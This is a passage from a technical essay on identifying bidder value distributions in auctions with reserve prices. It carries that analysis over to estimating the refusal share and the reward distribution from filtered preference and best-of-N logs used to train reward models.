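The numerator is the probability that exactly one potential bidder is active. There are N ways to choose that bidder, who has a value above R with probability 1 − α, and the other N − 1 all have values below R with probability α^(N−1). We divide by the probability that at least one bidder is active because auctions with no sale are missing from the data.

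With two potential bidders, the formula simplifies to 2α/(1 + α). The share of sales at the reserve is a third if the reserve screens out 20% of potential bidders, two thirds if it screens out 50%, and 89% if it screens out 80%.

To work backwards from the share to α, we need to know that no two values of α give the same share. Qi shows this by differentiating the formula. A quicker way is to divide its top and bottom by (1 − α)α^(N−1), which gives

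N / (1 + 1/α + 1/α² + … + 1/α^(N−1)).

Every fraction in the denominator gets smaller as α rises, so the share of sales at the reserve always increases with α.

The sales above the reserve then give the rest of F. Write q for F(v). The second-highest of N values is below v if all N are below v or if exactly one is above it. The probability of this is q^N + Nq^(N−1)(1 − q), which also increases with q, so each observed frequency of prices corresponds to one value of q. For example, suppose there are two potential bidders, α is 50%, and half of the sales above the reserve are below $64.64. Solving for q shows that about 65% of all potential bidders value the item at less than $64.64.

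Athey and Haile had already proved that, without a reserve, sale prices alone identify F in this model. For auctions with a reserve, they showed that one bid per auction identifies the distribution of values above R when the analyst also sees the number of participants. Qi shows that the concentration of sales at R also identifies α, without any count of participants. A dataset that leaves out sales with a single bidder would lose that information.

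### First-price auctions and the missing pile

In a first-price auction, a lone active bidder pays their own bid rather than the reserve price R. Bidders don't know how many rivals the reserve has screened out, so they bid as if they might have competition. Sales therefore don't cluster at R, where they could be counted.

The prices are also harder to interpret, because people bid less than the item is worth to them. If everyone bids optimally, a bidder with value v bids

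b(v) = v − ∫_R^v F(s)^(N−1) ds / F(v)^(N−1).

If values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the reserve is $50, a bidder who values the item at $80 bids $55.63 against one potential rival and $65.53 against four. With one potential rival and no reserve, the same bidder would bid $40.

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed how to go from bids back to values without assuming a formula for F. Let G(b) be the share of bids at or below b, and g(b) the density of bids at b. Without a reserve, the value behind a bid is

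v = b + G(b) / ((N − 1)g(b)).

An analyst who has the bids and knows N can estimate everything on the right-hand side. The analyst estimates G and g, uses them to convert each bid into a value, and then estimates the distribution of those values. The paper proves that this two-step estimator converges as fast as any nonparametric method can.

With a binding reserve, G and g describe only the active bidders, and Hu and Shum give the formula as

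v = b + (G(b) + α/(1 − α)) / ((N − 1)g(b)).

The unknown α now affects the value we infer from every bid, including bids far above the reserve. If α is large, each active bidder is likely to face little competition and can bid well below their value, so a given bid implies a higher value.

Qi proves that sale prices alone don't identify α or F above the reserve, even when the analyst knows N. To show this, Qi picks a different α and computes the bidders' values that would produce the same distribution of sale prices. Because the bidder with the highest value wins, a winner at percentile a of potential bidders pays the price at percentile (a^N − α^N)/(1 − α^N) of sale prices. Changing α changes which bidder is matched with each price, and the formula for optimal bids then gives that bidder's value.

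In the example with a $50 reserve and two potential bidders, values in the true population are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and α is 50%. The construction gives another population, with an α of 20%, that produces exactly the same sale prices.

| Sale price | Winner's value if α is 50% | Winner's value if α is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $55.63 | $80.00 | $71.67 |
| $62.50 (the highest) | $100.00 | $91.80 |

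The two populations differ in the distribution of values among bidders who took part, as well as among those who stayed away. So in first-price auctions, sale prices alone do not identify even the distribution of values among active bidders.

Qi's proof allows the rival α to be any number between 0 and 1, which is slightly too broad. In a valid rival population, bidders with higher values must make higher bids, and the proof doesn't check this. Some algebra shows that every α below the true one meets this condition, but higher ones may not. In this example, any α up to about 95% meets it. The theorem still holds, because one valid rival is enough to prove that the data don't identify α.

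### Two counts that restore identification

Counting the auctions that end without a sale, the equivalent of the all-refused count, solves the problem. An auction fails when all N potential bidders have values below R, so the share of auctions that fail is α^N. This share is 25% in the true population above and 4% in the rival population. The failure rate therefore gives us α, and sale prices then identify F above the reserve.

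Qi warns that datasets usually omit failed auctions. An alternative that works in both formats is to record the number of active bidders in each sale. If N is the same in every auction, the analyst doesn't need to know it in advance, since the largest number of active bidders in a large enough dataset will equal N. The share of sales in which all N potential bidders are active is (1 − α)^N/(1 − α^N), which falls as α rises. With two potential bidders, both are active in a third of sales if α is 50% and in two thirds if α is 20%.

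The idea of using these counts predates Qi's paper. Athey and Haile note that the number of active bidders follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, and credit Guerre and colleagues with observing that this distribution reveals both N and F(R). According to Qi, Guerre and colleagues used the number of active bidders and all of their bids to identify values in first-price auctions with a reserve. Qi shows that the winning bid is enough, which makes the result useful for Dutch auctions, since they end as soon as someone accepts the price.

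### When the number of potential bidders varies

Variation in N can replace both counts if the analyst knows N for each auction. Qi proves that, in either format, two different values of N, both above 1, are enough with data only on sales above the reserve.

Second-price auctions with two and three potential bidders can together identify the distribution of active bidders' values and α, the probability that a potential bidder is inactive. With two potential bidders, a price above the reserve means that both were active, so the price is the lower of two draws from that distribution. These prices identify the distribution. With three potential bidders, a price above the reserve means that either two or three were active. All three were active in a share (1 − α)/(1 + 2α) of such sales, which is 25% if α is 50% and 57% if α is 20%. Prices tend to be higher when three bidders are active than when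 two are, so prices in the larger auctions identify α. The share of these prices below the median value of active bidders is 69% when α is 50% and 61% when α is 20%.

In first-price auctions, the same distribution of values must explain the sale prices at both levels of N, even though people bid differently when they face more rivals. Qi compares the densities of the two sets of prices just above the reserve and proves that only one α can explain the difference.

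For second-price auctions, the data can also test the model. The number of sales at the reserve price gives one estimate of α, and the variation in N gives another. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong.

The argument requires α to be the same for every N. Shneyerov and Wong assumed this in a 2011 study of first-price auctions that used the sale price and the number of active bidders. Qi calls the study a notable exception to the lack of research on reserves and missing prices. According to Qi, one reason to expect a constant α is that a seller's best reserve doesn't depend on N. In a second-price auction, raising the reserve slightly affects revenue only if all but one of the bidders have values below it. The remaining bidder then either pays a little more or, if their value was barely above the old reserve, stays away. The probability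 that everyone else is below the reserve multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it doesn't affect which reserve is best. If values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the seller has no use for the item, the best reserve is $50 whether there are two potential bidders or twenty.

This result dates from 1981, and Qi extends it to sellers who dislike risk. The result requires v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) to increase with v, where f is the density of values, and assumes that sellers choose the reserve optimally. The link between the auctions would break if sellers set a higher reserve when they expected many bidders.

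### When nobody knows how many bidders there were

An analyst is more likely to know the number of active bidders than the number of potential ones. Suppose that N varies across auctions, that bidders know it, and that the dataset contains only the sale price and the number of active bidders. Qi proves that first-price data then identify α and F above the reserve but second-price data do not, which reverses the ranking of the two formats.

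In a second-price auction, people bid their values whatever the number of rivals, so once we know how many bidders were active, we can't learn anything from the price about how many the reserve screened out. A large pool of potential bidders with a high α can leave the same number of active bidders as a smaller pool with a low α. Qi gives a numerical example in which two such populations produce identical data. We couldn't tell them apart even if every active bidder's bid were recorded.

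In a first-price auction, people bid more when they have more potential rivals, even if some of those rivals never bid. The price therefore contains information about potential bidders who did not bid. In the earlier example, with a $50 reserve and values spread evenly from $0 to $100, suppose that half of the auctions have two potential bidders and half have three. The highest possible bid is $62.50 with two potential bidders and $70.83 with three. If an item sells for $68 and only two people bid, there must have been a third potential bidder.

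Qi's proof uses these high prices to estimate how often a bidder is hidden. For this example, it works as follows.

1. Among sales with three active bidders, 65% are above $62.50. It follows that each active bidder bids above $62.50 about 30% of the time when N is 3.
2. If all sales with two active bidders had a hidden third bidder, 51% of them would be above $62.50, since that is the probability that at least one of two such bidders bids that much.
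3. The actual figure is 30%, so about 60% of the sales with two active bidders had a hidden third.
4. There are five sales with two active bidders for every sale with three. Three of those five had a hidden bidder. When N is 3, the ratio of auctions with two active bidders to auctions with three is 3α/(1 − α). Setting this equal to 3 gives an α of 50%.

Once we know α, we can identify F above the reserve from the auctions with the largest possible number of active bidders, because no bidders go unrecorded in those auctions.

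Such sales can be very rare. If up to ten people are interested and α is 50%, all ten are active in at most one auction in 1,024. The highest possible bid with ten potential bidders is also close to the highest with nine, so only a narrow range of prices reveals a hidden bidder. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and a real dataset might contain almost none of the sales it relies on.

In the example, the density of sale prices also drops suddenly at $62.50, because auctions with two potential bidders never sell for more than that. *Nonparametric Identification of First-Price Auction with Unobserved Competition* (Guerre and Luo, 2019) builds a framework around discontinuities like this one.

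In 2010, An, Hu and Shum published another approach to first-price auctions with an unknown N. It needs two imperfect measures of N, such as the number of active bidders and an outside estimate of how many firms were interested. Among auctions with the same N, the errors in the outside estimate must be unrelated to both the bids and the number of active bidders.

The observed bids are a mixture of several distributions, one for each N. Hu and Shum arrange the joint frequencies of the bids and the two measures in matrices, and show that an eigenvalue decomposition separates the mixture. The eigenvalues are the bid densities for each N, and the eigenvectors give the probability of each number of active bidders for each N. The decomposition doesn't indicate which eigenvector belongs to which N, but the order can be determined because the number of active bidders can't exceed the number of potential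 ones. The formula for converting bids to values then applies to each N separately. In data from New Jersey procurement auctions, allowing for the unknown N made an economically meaningful difference to bidders' estimated profit margins.

For ascending auctions, Song showed in 2004 that an analyst who doesn't know N can still recover F from two bids per auction, as long as the analyst knows their ranks from the top. Suppose the third-highest value is $60. The two highest values are then independent draws from the part of F above $60, regardless of how many people took part, and the second-highest value is the lower of the two draws. With a reserve, this method recovers only the distribution of values above R. It can't recover α, because Qi's counterexample holds even when the analyst sees every active bidder's bid.

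Assuming that every auction has at least one potential bidder, Qi proves that adding the number of failed auctions to second-price data narrows α to a finite set, whose size is at most the largest possible N. Qi therefore calls α set identified.

The set contains only one value, although Qi's paper doesn't prove this. Suppose an α of 30% and an α of 50% both fit the data. Screening out 50% of bidders is the same as first screening out 28.6% at random and then 30% of the rest. For a given α, the numbers of active bidders, including the zeros, determine the distribution of N. The number of bidders left after the first step must therefore have the same distribution as the number of potential bidders when α is 30%. But the first step leaves some auctions with no bidders, and when α is 30% every auction has at least one potential bidder. So the two values of α can't both fit, and the same argument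 rules out any other pair. The argument fails if some items attract no interest at all, because a failed auction could then mean either that the reserve was too high or that nobody wanted the item.

The table summarises when the data point identify both α and F above the reserve.

| Potential bidders (N) | What the data contain | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | Sale prices | No | Yes |
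| Fixed and known | Sale prices and number of failed auctions | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed but unknown | Sale prices and number of active bidders | Yes | Yes |
| Varies, known for at least two values above 1 | Sale prices above the reserve | Yes | Yes |
| Varies and unknown | Sale prices and number of active bidders | Yes | No |
| Varies and unknown, but never zero | Sale prices, number of active bidders and number of failed auctions | Yes | Yes, by the argument above (Qi proves set identification) |

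### Secret reserves and online auctions

A public reserve keeps people with low values from bidding. If the reserve is secret, they don't know to stay away, so the record can include bids below it even when the item fails to sell. Freyberger and Larsen (2022) studied both cases for ascending auctions in which the number of bidders is unknown and items differ in ways the data don't show. According to Qi, their identification results depend on whether the reserve is secret or public and require at least two bids of known rank from each auction.

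Low bids can also go unrecorded in auctions without a reserve. In a week-long online auction, someone who arrives after the price has passed their value has no reason to bid, so their value is not recorded. The current price then works like a reserve that rises over time. Sellers often don't see all the bids or know how many people considered bidding. *A non-parametric approach for estimating consumer valuation distributions using second price auctions* (2023) estimates the distribution of values from how the selling price changes during the auction. Earlier nonparametric methods used only the final price and assumed that the number of bidders was known. The paper applies its method to seven-day eBay auctions of Xbox consoles.

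Hickman, Hubbard and Paarsch (2017), in *Identification and estimation of a bidding model for electronic auctions*, also observe only the number of people who bid, which is a lower bound on the number who took part. They show that this lower bound is enough to identify the process by which bidders arrive. They also find that treating online auctions as pure second-price auctions can bias the estimated distribution of values, because online auctions require bids to rise in fixed steps, which gives people a reason to bid less than their value.

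### What the theorems assume

Qi's results on reserve prices rest on the following assumptions.

- All potential bidders draw their values independently from the same F, which is continuous and doesn't depend on N.
- The reserve screens out the same share α in every auction.
- Bidders are risk neutral and bid optimally. In second-price auctions, this just means bidding one's value. In first-price auctions, it means that bidders know N and F and calculate the best bid.

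The assumption that α is constant across auctions is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose a seller sets a $50 reserve on every item, but half of the items are in better condition than the rest, which the dataset doesn't record. Each auction has two potential bidders, and the reserve screens out 20% of them for the better items and 80% for the worse ones, an average of 50%. Since most auctions of the worse items fail and disappear from the data, only 48% of sales are at the reserve. The formula for second-price auctions then gives an α of 32%, an error that more data would not correct.

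Differences between bidders can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose every auction has the same two potential bidders, a dealer whose value is below the reserve 20% of the time and an amateur whose value is below it 80% of the time. The average is again 50%. But now 81% of sales are at the reserve, mostly because only the dealer bids, and the formula gives an α of 68%. Athey and Haile show that, without a reserve, the sale price and the winner's identity can identify a separate distribution of values for each bidder. This doesn't work if all bidders are anonymous.

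Independence may be the hardest assumption to do without. Bidders' values are correlated if, for example, they all notice a scratch that the dataset doesn't mention. Athey and Haile prove that if values can be correlated in any way, second-price auctions identify their joint distribution only if the analyst sees every bid. The analyst can't see every bid when there is a binding reserve, because people who value the item below the reserve never bid.

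## How closely does a preference log resemble an auction?

A refusal filter hides outputs with low rewards, much as a reserve price hides bidders with low values. If we treat candidate outputs as bidders, most auction terms have a counterpart in preference data. The sale price does not, and most of the auction theorems rely on it.

### Outputs as bidders

No published paper appears to have drawn up the correspondence in this table.

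| Auction | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Item for sale | Prompt |
| Potential bidders | The N candidate outputs for the prompt |
| Bidder's value | Candidate's reward |
| Distribution of values, F | Distribution of reward over candidates, F |
| Reserve price, R | Acceptance threshold, t |
| Share of bidders screened out, α | Refusal share, α |
| Active bidders | Accepted outputs |
| Two-bidder auction with one active bidder | One-sided pair |
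| Auction with no sale | Prompt for which the filter refused every candidate |
| Sale price | Nothing, if the log contains only comparisons |

Some auction assumptions fit outputs better than they fit bidders. If a developer samples N outputs from one model with the same prompt and settings, the outputs are independent draws from one distribution by construction, whereas economists have to assume this about bidders. The developer also usually knows N. But prompts differ, as items for sale do, and pooling data across prompts can make refusals look correlated.

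A log of pairs in which the filter accepted both outputs is like a record of two-bidder auctions in which both people bid. Auction datasets also include prices and, usually, sales to a lone bidder.

*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) treats language models as literal bidders. Four models each answer an instruction and declare the quality of their answer, which the paper equates with its length. The dataset's owner keeps the two best answers and pays both suppliers according to the quality of the second-best. The scheme is meant to save money and encourage honest declarations, and it isn't used to infer a distribution of quality. But each answer comes with a number for its declared quality, which an ordinary preference log lacks.

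### Annotators as bidders

The annotators can also be seen as the bidders. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each annotator their own reward function and allow for the possibility that annotators may misreport their preferences in order to influence the model. In one version, annotators distribute probability across the answers to show how strongly they favour each one. The developer combines these opinions and, borrowing from auction theory, imposes costs that make it in the annotators' interest to report honestly.

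Treating annotators as bidders suits the study of incentives but fits the missing-data problem less well. A filter removes outputs, while the annotators who would have judged them stay in the dataset and label other pairs. Annotators also don't compete for an output that only one of them can have. In Park and colleagues' model, the same combined opinion applies to all of them, as an election result applies to all voters. The distribution of values would correspond to the distribution of tastes across people, which a count of refused outputs does not measure.

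The reserve-price model suits outputs better than a model with an entry cost, because outputs don't choose whether to take part. The entry-cost model would be the closest match for annotators if those with weak preferences skipped the task because reading two long answers wasn't worth the effort. Qi analyses such auctions too, and finds that the share of potential bidders who stay away depends on how many rivals they expect.

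### The missing price

A comparison label shows which output won, but not the reward of either one. Suppose a developer samples two candidates from the same model and calls them first and second in the order drawn. The two are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the first wins half of all comparisons whatever the reward distribution F is. It still wins half after a filter removes every pair with a refused candidate, because the filter applies the same rule to both. The first candidate's win rate would therefore be 50% both for a model whose outputs are all equally good and for one whose answers are sometimes excellent and sometimes terrible.

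If each pair has one vote and we ignore the text, the labels contain no information about F. Repeated votes on the same pair do contain some, because how often annotators agree depends on the difference in rewards. Under Bradley-Terry, two annotators with the same tastes agree half the time when the outputs have equal rewards, and 91% of the time when the rewards differ by 3. But *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair.

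The paper also argues that win rates are a poor substitute for a price, even with many votes. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements about the same size. The paper proves that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because the developer may have to trade an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another.

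Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, which is closer to a price than a plain comparison is. The annotators covered more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer per pair than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on the comparisons. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data used in the test, but the result does show that the amounts are more than noise. Unlike winning bidders in an auction, though, the annotators did not have to pay.

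Willingness to pay measures rewards for all prompts in a common unit, but it still gives only the difference between two answers, so it doesn't set a common zero. If someone would pay $5 to replace y with y', we learn that the reward of y' is $5 higher, but not whether either answer clears a threshold.

### A common zero

To estimate F from a pool of prompts, we need a common zero, but comparisons leave each prompt's rewards free to shift separately.

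Rawat gives an example in which such shifts reverse an ordering. The task is to decide whether to keep or replace an engine, given its mileage. Keeping the engine has a true reward of 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, but the formula behind direct preference optimization recovers rewards of 0.24 and 0.30. The recovered rewards still predict every comparison perfectly, because the difference between keeping and replacing is exactly right within each mileage level. However, a threshold of 0.5 on the true rewards would accept keeping the engine only at low mileage, and no threshold on the recovered rewards can do that.

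Preference comparisons leave one unknown constant per prompt. Auction data avoid this problem because all prices are in money. Athey and Haile consider items whose recorded characteristics, such as size, add the same amount to every bidder's value. If the rest of each bidder's value is independent of those characteristics and of other bidders' values, sale prices identify both parts, up to one constant for the entire dataset.

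Ratings can supply the missing level. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that when a reward model learns to predict ratings, its error has two parts. One is the error in predicting the differences between answers to the same prompt, and the other is the gap between the model's average score for the prompt and the average rating. Bradley-Terry training has no equivalent of the second part.

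They tested the effect of the second part of the error on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They trained one version of a small reward model on both parts and another only on the first. They then used each version to select the top-scoring 30% from a pool of answers to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the version trained only on differences was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%, but the answers selected with it were rated 0.12 points lower on average. High accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that a single threshold will work across prompts.

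Reward models trained only on comparisons still learn something about levels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six published reward models, three of them trained on comparisons, and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the original scores must have contained useful information about which prompts had better answers. The models trained on comparisons presumably picked this up through the way neural networks generalise from one text to another, since their training objective doesn't reward it.

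Differences between prompts also accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores on HelpSteer2, a later dataset, but for essentially none of the variance in the human ratings. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of answers in one part of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other part and 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect real differences, because the two datasets have different sources of answers and different raters. Still, treating a fitted score as a value in the auction sense assumes a zero point that the comparisons didn't determine.

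### Counting refusals without a scale

Counts of accepted and refused candidates don't depend on the scale of the reward. If we replace every reward r by 10r + 3, or by any other increasing function of r, and change the threshold in the same way, the filter refuses the same candidates. We can also shift the rewards by a different amount for each prompt, as long as we shift that prompt's threshold by the same amount. We can calculate the refusal share from the counts without measuring any rewards.

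An acceptance decision resembles the anchor labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, which record whether an output exceeds each of two fixed levels. In an accepted-only log, every output has the same label, so the labels are uninformative without the refusals.

Counts and comparisons together can show where an output stands among all candidates. Suppose a filter refuses the worst 40% of candidates for a prompt. The median accepted output is then better than 70% of all candidates, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Comparisons are enough to find the median accepted output, and the count gives the 40%. Qi takes a similar approach to auctions, describing both bidders and the reserve price by their percentiles in the distribution of values.

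### Outputs don't shade their bids

In a first-price auction, people bid less than the item is worth to them, by an amount that depends on the number of rivals. An output's reward doesn't depend on how many other outputs the developer samples, so outputs are like bidders in a second-price auction, who bid their values. But when a log contains the best output's reward, the recorded number is the winner's, as in a first-price auction. Neither the theorems for first-price auctions nor those for second-price auctions directly cover this combination.

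In first-price auctions where N varies and is unknown, bidders' response to the number of rivals identifies α. Outputs have no such response because they involve no shading, so a preference log lacks this source of information. Qi's negative result for second-price auctions still carries over, because it requires only that bids equal values.

For example, suppose every prompt has two candidates and the filter refuses half of all candidates. Among prompts with at least one accepted output, two thirds have one and one third have two. A filter that refuses only 20% would produce the same proportions if six prompts in eleven had one candidate and the other five had two. If rewards above the threshold have the same distribution in both cases, the logs are identical, even if they contain the reward of every accepted output. Developers can avoid this problem by recording the number of candidates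 for each prompt, but the datasets they release may not include it.

### Recording only the best of N

The following derivation applies the auction arguments to a best-of-N log and isn't a published result. A model produces N candidates for each prompt, with rewards drawn independently from a continuous distribution F. A filter refuses any candidate with a reward below t. If any candidates remain, the log records the highest remaining reward, on a scale shared by all prompts. Otherwise it records nothing.

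The best of N candidates has a reward at or below v only if all N do, which has probability F(v)^N. The filter refuses all of them with probability α^N. If G is the distribution of recorded rewards, then

G(v) = (F(v)^N − α^N) / (1 − α^N), for v at or above t.

Solving for F gives

F(v) = [α^N + (1 − α^N)G(v)]^(1/N).

Any α between 0 and 1 produces a valid distribution, because the right-hand side equals α at the threshold, increases with G, and reaches 1 at the highest reward. If the log has only one value of N, every such α fits it equally well. A preference log also has no bidding strategies, which could rule out some values of α in a first-price auction.

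The practical consequences depend on N. The table shows the share of all candidates that are worse than the median recorded output.

| Refusal share α | N = 2 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 84% |
| 50% | 79% | 85% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% |

With four candidates, this figure changes little whether the filter refuses 20% or 50% of them, because the best of the four is usually well above the threshold either way. We still can't tell from the log which refusal share is correct.

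A second value of N solves the problem. Suppose that some prompts have two candidates and others have four, with the same F and the same threshold. Differentiating G gives the density of recorded rewards,

N·F(v)^(N−1)·f(v) / (1 − α^N),

where f is the density of F. At the threshold, F(v) is α. If we divide the density there for N = 4 by the density for N = 2, the unknown f(t) cancels, provided it isn't zero. The ratio is

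4α³(1 − α²) / (2α(1 − α⁴)) = 2α² / (1 + α²).

The ratio is 0.08 if α is 20%, 0.4 if α is 50%, and 0.78 if α is 80%. Because it always increases with α, it identifies α, and the formula for F then gives the distribution above the threshold.

The same argument works for any two values of N. If N₁ is the larger, the ratio is

(N₁/N₂) · α^(N₁−N₂) · (1 − α^N₂) / (1 − α^N₁).

This expression, apart from the constant N₁/N₂, also appears in Qi's proof for first-price auctions, which shows that it increases with α. In that proof, it comes from the second derivatives of the price distributions' quantile functions at the reserve price, because bid shading makes the first derivatives zero. Without shading, the densities are enough to derive it.

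It's hard to estimate a density at the edge of the data, but the rest of the log contains the same information. Take the median recorded reward for prompts with two candidates. Among prompts with four candidates, the share of recorded rewards below that median is

(0.25 + 0.75α²) / (1 + α²).

That comes to 27% if α is 20%, 35% if α is 50%, and 45% if α is 80%. With 1,000 recorded rewards for each N and a true α of 50%, the standard error of the estimated α would be about 7 percentage points.

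This calculation uses only the order of the rewards, so their units don't matter, but the order must be valid across prompts. If each prompt's rewards had their own unknown shift, the threshold would fall at a different point on the recorded scale for each prompt. The method also fails if the developer samples more candidates for harder prompts, because F would then differ between the two groups.

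Most best-of-N datasets contain a winner and a loser, but no rewards. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* examines what a reward model learns from such pairs when there are no refusals. Suppose the loser is a separate random draw from the model and each output is rare. The log-ratio formula for independently drawn winners and losers then gives a fitted reward of (N − 1)·log F(v) plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The fitted reward therefore reflects an output's rank among the candidates and does not preserve the original spacing of the rewards.

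The formula suggests a way to estimate α without recorded rewards, though this too is a derivation and not a result from the paper. A loser drawn at random is in effect the best of one candidate, so each pair combines two values of N. Suppose the winner is the best accepted output of N candidates, and the developer redraws the loser until the filter accepts it. Over the accepted outputs, the fitted reward is still (N − 1)·log F(v) plus a constant, and F(v) rises from α at the threshold to 1 at the top. The fitted rewards of the best and worst accepted outputs for a prompt therefore differ by (N − 1)·log(1/α). With N = 4, the difference is 2.1 if α is 50% and 4.8 if it is 20%. The calculation only compares outputs for the same prompt, so it doesn't need a common zero across prompts.

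The conditions are demanding because the judge must always pick the best candidate and the developer needs enough samples from the same prompt to estimate the two extremes. Developers also usually take the loser from the same N candidates as the winner. The paper shows that, for data without refusals, Bradley-Terry then no longer fits exactly, although the approximation improves as N grows.

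## What can be recovered when the threshold is known, and when it is not?

Suppose a filter refuses a candidate output exactly when its reward is below a threshold t, which is the same for every prompt. "Knowing the threshold" can then mean knowing its level, t, or the share of candidates refused, α = F(t). The level is usually much easier to learn than the share.

### The level

If the log recorded rewards, the lowest accepted reward would reveal t, just as the lowest sale price in a large sample reveals a reserve price. In the ten invented prompts, the threshold is 1 and the lowest reward among the 12 accepted candidates is 1.1. The method only requires the model to produce some outputs just above the threshold.

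A preference log records choices instead of rewards, but a similar argument works within a prompt. Suppose annotators compare many accepted outputs for the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, we can infer the differences between the rewards from their choices, and the worst accepted output has a reward close to the threshold t. If t is the same for every prompt, we can use it as a common reference point to compare rewards across prompts. Say the best accepted output is 3 above the worst on one prompt and 1 above the worst on another. The two best outputs then have rewards of about t + 3 and t + 1, so the first is better by about 2.

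Without a filter, we could not learn this from comparisons within prompts. So a filter with a fixed threshold adds some information as well as removing some. This is a derivation, not a published result. The method fails if each prompt has only two accepted outputs, because the worse of the two may be far above t. It also fails on easy prompts, where even the model's worst output may be well above t.

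As with a reserve price, knowing the level of the threshold isn't enough to determine the share α. To learn α, we need either an assumption about the shape of F or some kind of count.

### Inferring the share from the shape of accepted rewards

*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) describes Francis Galton's 1897 analysis of the times of American trotting horses that had qualified by covering a mile in at most 2 minutes 30 seconds. Galton knew this threshold but not the share of horses that missed it, because nobody kept records of the slower horses or of how many there were. He assumed that the times of all the horses followed a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation from the times of those that qualified.

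The same assumption works for rewards. Suppose that they are normal with an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1, and that the filter refuses everything below 0. The average accepted reward is then

μ + φ(μ)/Φ(μ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. This average rises with μ, so each value of it corresponds to one μ and one refusal share, Φ(−μ).

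| Average accepted reward | Average over all candidates | Refusal share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | −1 | 84% |
| 0.798 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.288 | 1 | 16% |

If we don't know the standard deviation of the rewards before filtering, the average accepted reward is not enough to identify their distribution. An average of 0.798 also fits a model whose rewards have a mean of −1.52 and a standard deviation of 1.52, in which case the filter refuses 84% of candidates. But the accepted rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.68 instead of 0.60, so the two models can be told apart. According to Daskalakis and colleagues, work by Hotelling and Tukey in the 1940s showed that for normal distributions and any given acceptance region, the mean and variance of the accepted cases correspond to exactly one mean and variance for all cases.

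We don't even need to know the level. *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (Liu, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three moments of the accepted data. For a single reward, the method has three steps.

1. Calculate the skewness of the accepted rewards, which measures how lopsided their distribution is. A complete normal distribution has a skewness of 0. Cutting off its lower part leaves a longer tail on the right, and the paper proves that the skewness always rises as the cut removes more. It is 0.66 if the filter refuses 20% of candidates, 1.00 if it refuses 50%, and 1.27 if it refuses 80%. The skewness therefore reveals the refusal share.
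2. Use the refusal share to work out how much the cut reduced the spread, and so find the original standard deviation.
3. Use both to work out how much the cut raised the mean, and so find the original mean.

Skewness doesn't change if we add a constant to every reward or multiply them all by a positive number. Under Bradley-Terry, comparisons within a prompt determine rewards up to a constant, so they also determine the skewness. With many accepted outputs for one prompt and many votes on each pair, we could therefore estimate α from an accepted-only log. The estimate would be noisy, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points even with 1,000 accepted rewards measured exactly and a true α of 50%.

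This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. If they instead follow an exponential distribution with an unknown starting point, the accepted part is also exponential and has a skewness of 2 whatever the threshold, so the skewness contains no information about the share.

If we assume nothing about the shape of the reward distribution, the same accepted data fit any refusal share. For example, the accepted rewards in the middle row of the table look like the right half of a bell curve. One explanation is a normal distribution cut in the middle. Another is that the density falls steadily to zero between the threshold at 0 and −0.28, in which case the filter refuses only 10% of candidates. A third is that the model writes poor answers 90% of the time, which gives the distribution a large second peak far below the threshold. Checking whether the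 accepted rewards look like part of a normal distribution doesn't rule out the second or third explanation, because all three give the same distribution above the threshold.

### Counting accepted outputs

Using counts requires no assumption about the shape of F. We assume for now that the filter refuses each candidate independently with the same probability α. The formulas below apply elementary probability to the three logs and are not published results about preference data.

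Log 1 keeps only comparisons between accepted outputs. With two candidates per prompt, every prompt in the log has exactly two accepted outputs whatever α is, so α can't be estimated from the counts.

With three candidates per prompt, log 1 becomes informative. A prompt appears in the log if at least two of its candidates survive. All three survive with probability (1 − α)³, and exactly two survive with probability 3α(1 − α)². Among the prompts in the log, the share with three accepted outputs is therefore

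(1 − α)/(1 + 2α).

The same expression appeared in second-price auctions with three potential bidders. If the share is s, then α = (1 − s)/(1 + 2s). With 1,000 prompts in the log and a true α of 50%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for the method based on skewness.

An analyst can therefore recover the refusal share from a log that records no refusals, provided that developers sample at least three candidates per prompt and keep all comparisons between the accepted ones. Three accepted outputs produce three pairs and two produce one, so the analyst can count the accepted outputs for each prompt by grouping its pairs. If the developer publishes only one pair per prompt, these counts are lost.

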